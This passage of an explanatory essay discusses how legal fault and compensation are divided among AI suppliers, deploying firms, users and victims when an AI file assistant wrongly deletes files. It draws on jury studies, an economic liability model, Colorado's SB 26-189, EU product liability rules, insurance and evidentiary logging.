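The absolute measure shows 2 points of the AI's share moving to the victim and 6 to the user, while the proportional measure shows no shift beyond rounding. Another participant started with the same numbers but ended with 25 percent for the victim, 30 for the company and 45 for the user. Both measures show blame shifting to the victim and the user in that case, and the extra 15 points would cost the victim $15,000.

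Blame moved to the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 answers (73 percent) by the absolute measure. By the proportional measure, it moved to them in 26 of 95 answers (27 percent). The second total excludes two answers that had put all of the fault on the AI.

The higher figure depends on the view that a company should answer for everything its AI does. Nguyen and colleagues support that view by comparing the AI to an employee, whose fault the law assigns to the employer, and to a defective product. The employee comparison fits the file case poorly because the assistant was working on the accounting firm's drive, which makes the firm look like its employer too. The lower figure is better evidence that people shift an AI's blame to humans they first judged not to deserve it. But some of those changes may just be inconsistency, which can't be ruled out because no comparison group answered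 a second time with the AI still on the list.

California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously, but jurors can still believe it did. Those who do may shift some of the assistant's share of the blame to the employee or the client without saying so.

A client that kept no copies might also get more than 10 percent of the blame. In the data loss case, participants assigned the victim an average of 41 percent in the second phase. But he managed the server and had ignored two emails recommending backups, whereas the client had trusted a professional with its records.

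### Changing the verdict to change the payment

Jurors who know the payment rules might adjust their percentages to get the result they want. An earlier comparison by Best and Donohue suggested that they do. In states that bar victims with more than half of the fault from recovering damages, juries were less likely to assign victims that much fault. But those states may differ in other ways.

In the third phase, Nguyen and colleagues taught some participants a rule with a threshold, such as contributory negligence, and the others only rules without one. Only 10 of 258 answers (3.9 percent) from participants who had learned about a threshold changed enough to cross one, as did 3 of 131 (2.3 percent) from the rest. One participant cut the victim's share from 50 to 49 percent, just enough to allow compensation, and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised the company's share from 10 to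 51 percent by assuming that it had told the user the data would be safe, which the case description did not mention.

Overall, learning about a threshold raised the chance of a result favoring the victim by 3.9 percentage points (plausible range 0.3 to 7.6). The study was too small to measure each rule's effect precisely. For the rule that makes a defendant pay the others' shares only if that defendant holds most of the fault, the effect could have been as large as 15 points.

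Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care and unintentionally contributes to a harm that can't be divided. The victim could then collect from the company even if blame shifted from the AI to a user with no money. They point out that Nevada and Oregon generally use separate liability but make an exception for some pollution cases. They also infer from the third phase that jurors would be unlikely to invent a company's fault just to make it pay.

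The proposal would not help when blame shifts only to the victim, which happened in 23 of the 97 answers by the absolute measure. It also would not help against a company that the jury found blameless. Nguyen and colleagues accept that it could burden small AI companies. It could also burden users, because they would be jointly liable. If a small supplier went bankrupt, a careless user with savings might have to pay its share. In the file case, the proposal would make little difference to the client as long as the accounting firm could pay.

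### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Participants usually gave more fault to whoever had the greater duty and ability to prevent the harm. Many economists similarly recommend placing liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. That party will then pay for any precaution that costs less than the losses it prevents.

In the file case, comparing the files' contents would cost the supplier an assumed 10 cents per list. An employee who spent five seconds on each of the 4,000 files would need more than five and a half hours, which costs about $333 at $60 an hour. The supplier can therefore prevent the detector's mistakes far more cheaply. But no single party can prevent every part of the loss most cheaply, because the firm is better placed to back up its drive and the client could have scanned its originals before handing them over.

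Sometimes both parties should take care, though the more one does, the less the other's care is worth. At the 45 percent catch rate used earlier, wrong lists cost $5.50 per suggestion. If the supplier compares contents, the loss falls to $0.55. Having the employee read a better screen more closely would then cost $0.28 in time and cut the loss to $0.24, so it is still just worth doing. Without the supplier's comparison, the same reading would cut the loss by $3.08.

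If the supplier had to pay for every loss, the firm would have no financial reason to spend that $0.28. A fixed 50–50 split would not fix this, because spending $0.28 would save the firm only about $0.15. A negligence rule can give both parties the right incentive. A supplier that has taken reasonable care owes nothing, so a careless firm would bear the whole remaining loss. This works only if courts can tell what reasonable care was and whether each party took it.

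Negligence also may not discourage people from doing a risky thing too often, a weakness Herbosch discusses. A supplier that avoids liability by taking reasonable care with each suggestion has little reason to make fewer suggestions.

### A model of developer and operator liability

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models the conflict between a developer's incentives and an operator's. The operator is an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, who uses AI to decide whether to take a risky action.

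The action brings the operator a benefit V. With probability q, conditions are bad, and the action causes someone else a larger harm H and the operator a loss d, from damage to reputation or concern for the victim. The AI reports whether conditions are good. Its accuracy is the probability that the report is sound, meaning that it rests on sound information and is therefore correct. An unsound report is no better than a coin toss. The operator can pay k for a check that exposes an unsound report with probability m. The developer can spend money on accuracy, but customers can't see how much.

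If the operator must pay for the harm, it has the right incentives to check the report and choose the action. But the developer makes no effort to improve accuracy, because it doesn't pay for the harm and can't charge more for an improvement that customers can't see. If the developer must pay instead, it invests in accuracy, but the operator may stop checking.

One of the paper's examples sets V and d at 4, H at 20, q at 30 percent, m at 80 percent and k at 0.2. With these values, the formulas imply that an operator who must pay for the harm will do the following:

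- ignore the AI if its accuracy is below about 14 percent
- check favorable reports if its accuracy is between 14 and 89 percent
- act on favorable reports without checking if its accuracy is above 89 percent.

An operator who does not have to pay never checks and goes ahead whenever the AI reports good conditions.

Checking also reduces the developer's incentive to make the AI accurate. With the same values, each additional percentage point of accuracy reduces the compensation a liable developer expects to pay by 0.03 if operators don't check, but by only 0.006 if they do, because checks catch most of the remaining mistakes. If operators get better at checking, the developer may therefore choose to make the AI less accurate.

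De Chiara and colleagues find that operator liability can be better than developer liability only when it leads to worthwhile checking. Once an AI is accurate enough that nobody needs to check it, developer liability is better because it still encourages improvement. But if customers could see how accurate the AI was, operator liability would give both sides the right incentives, since the developer could charge more for a better product. Published error rates would therefore strengthen the case for making the accounting firm pay.

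Another option is to hold the operator liable if it did not check the AI's suggestion, and the developer liable if it did. This encourages checking, sometimes too much, because people may check only to shift liability. It also requires proof that a check took place, and the proof can be misleading. An employee could open three files at random and learn nothing, but the log would still show a check. The operator and developer could also each bear a percentage of the liability. A larger share for the operator encourages checking but gives the developer less reason to invest in safety.

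The model fits suggested actions imperfectly. The operator in the model decides to consult the AI, whereas the employee was doing something else when the box appeared. The model also assumes that checks work equally well every time, so it leaves out approval fatigue. In its example, checking is never worthwhile if it catches less than about 11 percent of unsound reports. Anthropic's testers did slightly better than that overall but worse late in a session. The comparison is loose because the example's units are invented. Still, a rule that relies on users to check may fail if they rarely catch anything. The model also assumes both sides can pay in full, but an employee could not.

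### The case against putting everything on the supplier

The supplier can fix its detector for all customers at once, which is a strong reason to make the supplier pay for the detector's mistakes. It is harder to justify making the supplier pay for every loss that follows an accepted suggestion.

One objection to making the supplier cover every loss is that careful customers would subsidize careless ones. Suppose half of the firms can restore deleted files and lose an average of $0.28 per suggestion, while the other half cannot and lose $5.50. If the supplier raised its price equally for everyone to cover these losses, each firm would pay about $2.89 more per suggestion. The careful firms would pay about ten times their own average loss, and the careless ones would have less reason to make their files recoverable.

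Herbosch adds that AI can benefit people who don't pay for it, as when a safer self-driving car protects cyclists. If the developer paid for all the harm but could not charge for all the benefits, it might not build a useful product. But reducing its liability would leave more of the harm with victims, who often could not have prevented it. Herbosch therefore suggests that society could cover part of the cost through subsidies or compulsory insurance. This argument is weak for the file assistant, because a tidier drive benefits hardly anyone outside the firm that pays for it.

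Herbosch would let involuntary victims claim against both the developer and the deployer, then divide responsibility between them according to what the deployer knew. The better a deployer understands an AI's limits, the more care it must take, which gives the developer a reason to explain those limits. A supplier would shift some responsibility to the firm by writing "contents not compared" in the box, but would keep most of it if it wrote only "duplicates".

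### Relative fault in Colorado

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law in May 2026, addresses how AI companies and their customers share fault in discrimination cases. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, and covers software that materially influences important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care.

If such a decision leads to a claim under the state's discrimination laws, a court must decide how much of the fault lies with developers and how much with deployers. The law doesn't expand joint and several liability, and it doesn't assign part of the liability to the claimant unless existing law does.

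Suppose hiring software recommends rejecting an applicant, a manager clicks Accept, and a court finds unlawful discrimination and sets damages at $100,000. If the developer was 60 percent at fault and the employer 40 percent, under separate liability the developer would pay $60,000 and the employer $40,000. The law would still apply even though the manager accepted the recommendation, because a recommendation can materially influence a person's decision. But the developer is liable under this law only if the employer used the software in a way the developer intended, advertised or otherwise provided for.

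Colorado also prevents the two companies from using a contract to undo this division of liability. A clause that makes one company cover the other's liability for the other's own discriminatory conduct is generally void, although either company can buy insurance.

The law gives people who receive an unfavorable decision a right to human review where that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, consider the underlying evidence, understand the main factors behind the software's output, and not simply default to that output. An employee who approved 4,000 deletions from a list of names would fall far short of these requirements.

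The Colorado law does not cover the file case because tidying a drive is not a decision about a person's access to a job or service. So the supplier could still ask the firm to indemnify it.

### The victim's own fault in the EU

Under Article 13 of the EU's product liability directive, a court may reduce or remove the supplier's liability if the victim's fault contributed to the damage. The directive sets no formula or threshold. Its recitals give the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage.

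Suppose a user accepts an AI assistant's offer to delete "duplicate" holiday photographs after reading that the assistant has not compared them, and then pays €500 to recover them. A court that found the user 40 percent responsible could reduce the award from €500 to €300.

If a houseguest had accepted the offer on the owner's computer instead, the owner could normally claim the full €500, because a third party's fault doesn't reduce the award. But the fault of someone the victim is responsible for can reduce it, and who that includes may depend on national law. For losses the directive covers, its treatment of third parties works much like joint and several liability, since the supplier bears the risk that the other careless person can't pay.

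### Insurance

Insurance can pay the client even when neither defendant could pay $90,000 itself. Suppose the accounting firm has professional liability insurance that covers AI mistakes, with a $10,000 deductible. If the firm owed the client $90,000, the insurer would pay $80,000 and could usually take over the firm's claim against the supplier. How the loss is finally divided would still depend on fault and on any limits in the contract.

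An insurer may also learn about the danger sooner than its customers do. With the file case's numbers and a 13.6 percent catch rate, an employee who gets one list each workday would cause a $100,000 loss about once in 46 years. Few firms would learn from experience at that rate, but an insurer with 1,000 customers, each with one such employee, would see about 22 losses a year.

The expected loss is $2,160 a year per employee. Comparing the files' contents would reduce it to $216, and making deleted files recoverable would reduce it to $108. An insurer that offered lower premiums for these features would give firms a reason to demand them from suppliers. If the insurer charged every firm the same premium, insurance would weaken the incentive to take care, much as full supplier liability does.

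### Logs as evidence

The jury can't divide fault sensibly without knowing what happened on the screen. These records would help most:

| Question | Useful record |
|---|---|
| Who proposed the deletion? | The user's last instruction, if any, and the event that triggered the offer |
| What did the employee see? | A screenshot, or the exact version of the box with its wording, buttons and preselected option |
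| Did the employee check? | When the box appeared, which files the employee opened, when they clicked and whether they had refused before |
| What did the assistant do? | The software version, the list of files, the reason for each match and the deletions |
| Who allowed it? | The permission and backup settings, with the name of whoever last changed them |

These records could move the percentages in either direction, though no log can show what the employee understood. If the employee opened 20 files and found only true duplicates, the jury should assign the employee less of the fault. A click after two seconds suggests carelessness, but less strongly if the assistant had already shown 60 harmless boxes that day. If an administrator had turned off the recycle bin, more of the fault would belong to the firm.

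The supplier usually controls the records, though it may be a defendant. Automatically copying them to the firm's own account would make later changes easier to detect. The records also have to be kept long enough, because a client may not ask for its files until months after the deletion. Colorado's law requires developers and deployers to keep compliance records for at least three years. For developers, these include software version numbers and lists of changes. The law doesn't specifically require images of what users saw, and without them a version number helps only if the supplier can still reproduce the old screen.

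Logs can also expose private information, so they should not store the contents of the client's files. They could instead store a digital fingerprint of each file, which is a short code calculated from its contents. Matching fingerprints would show that two files were almost certainly identical, even if the assistant had since deleted one.
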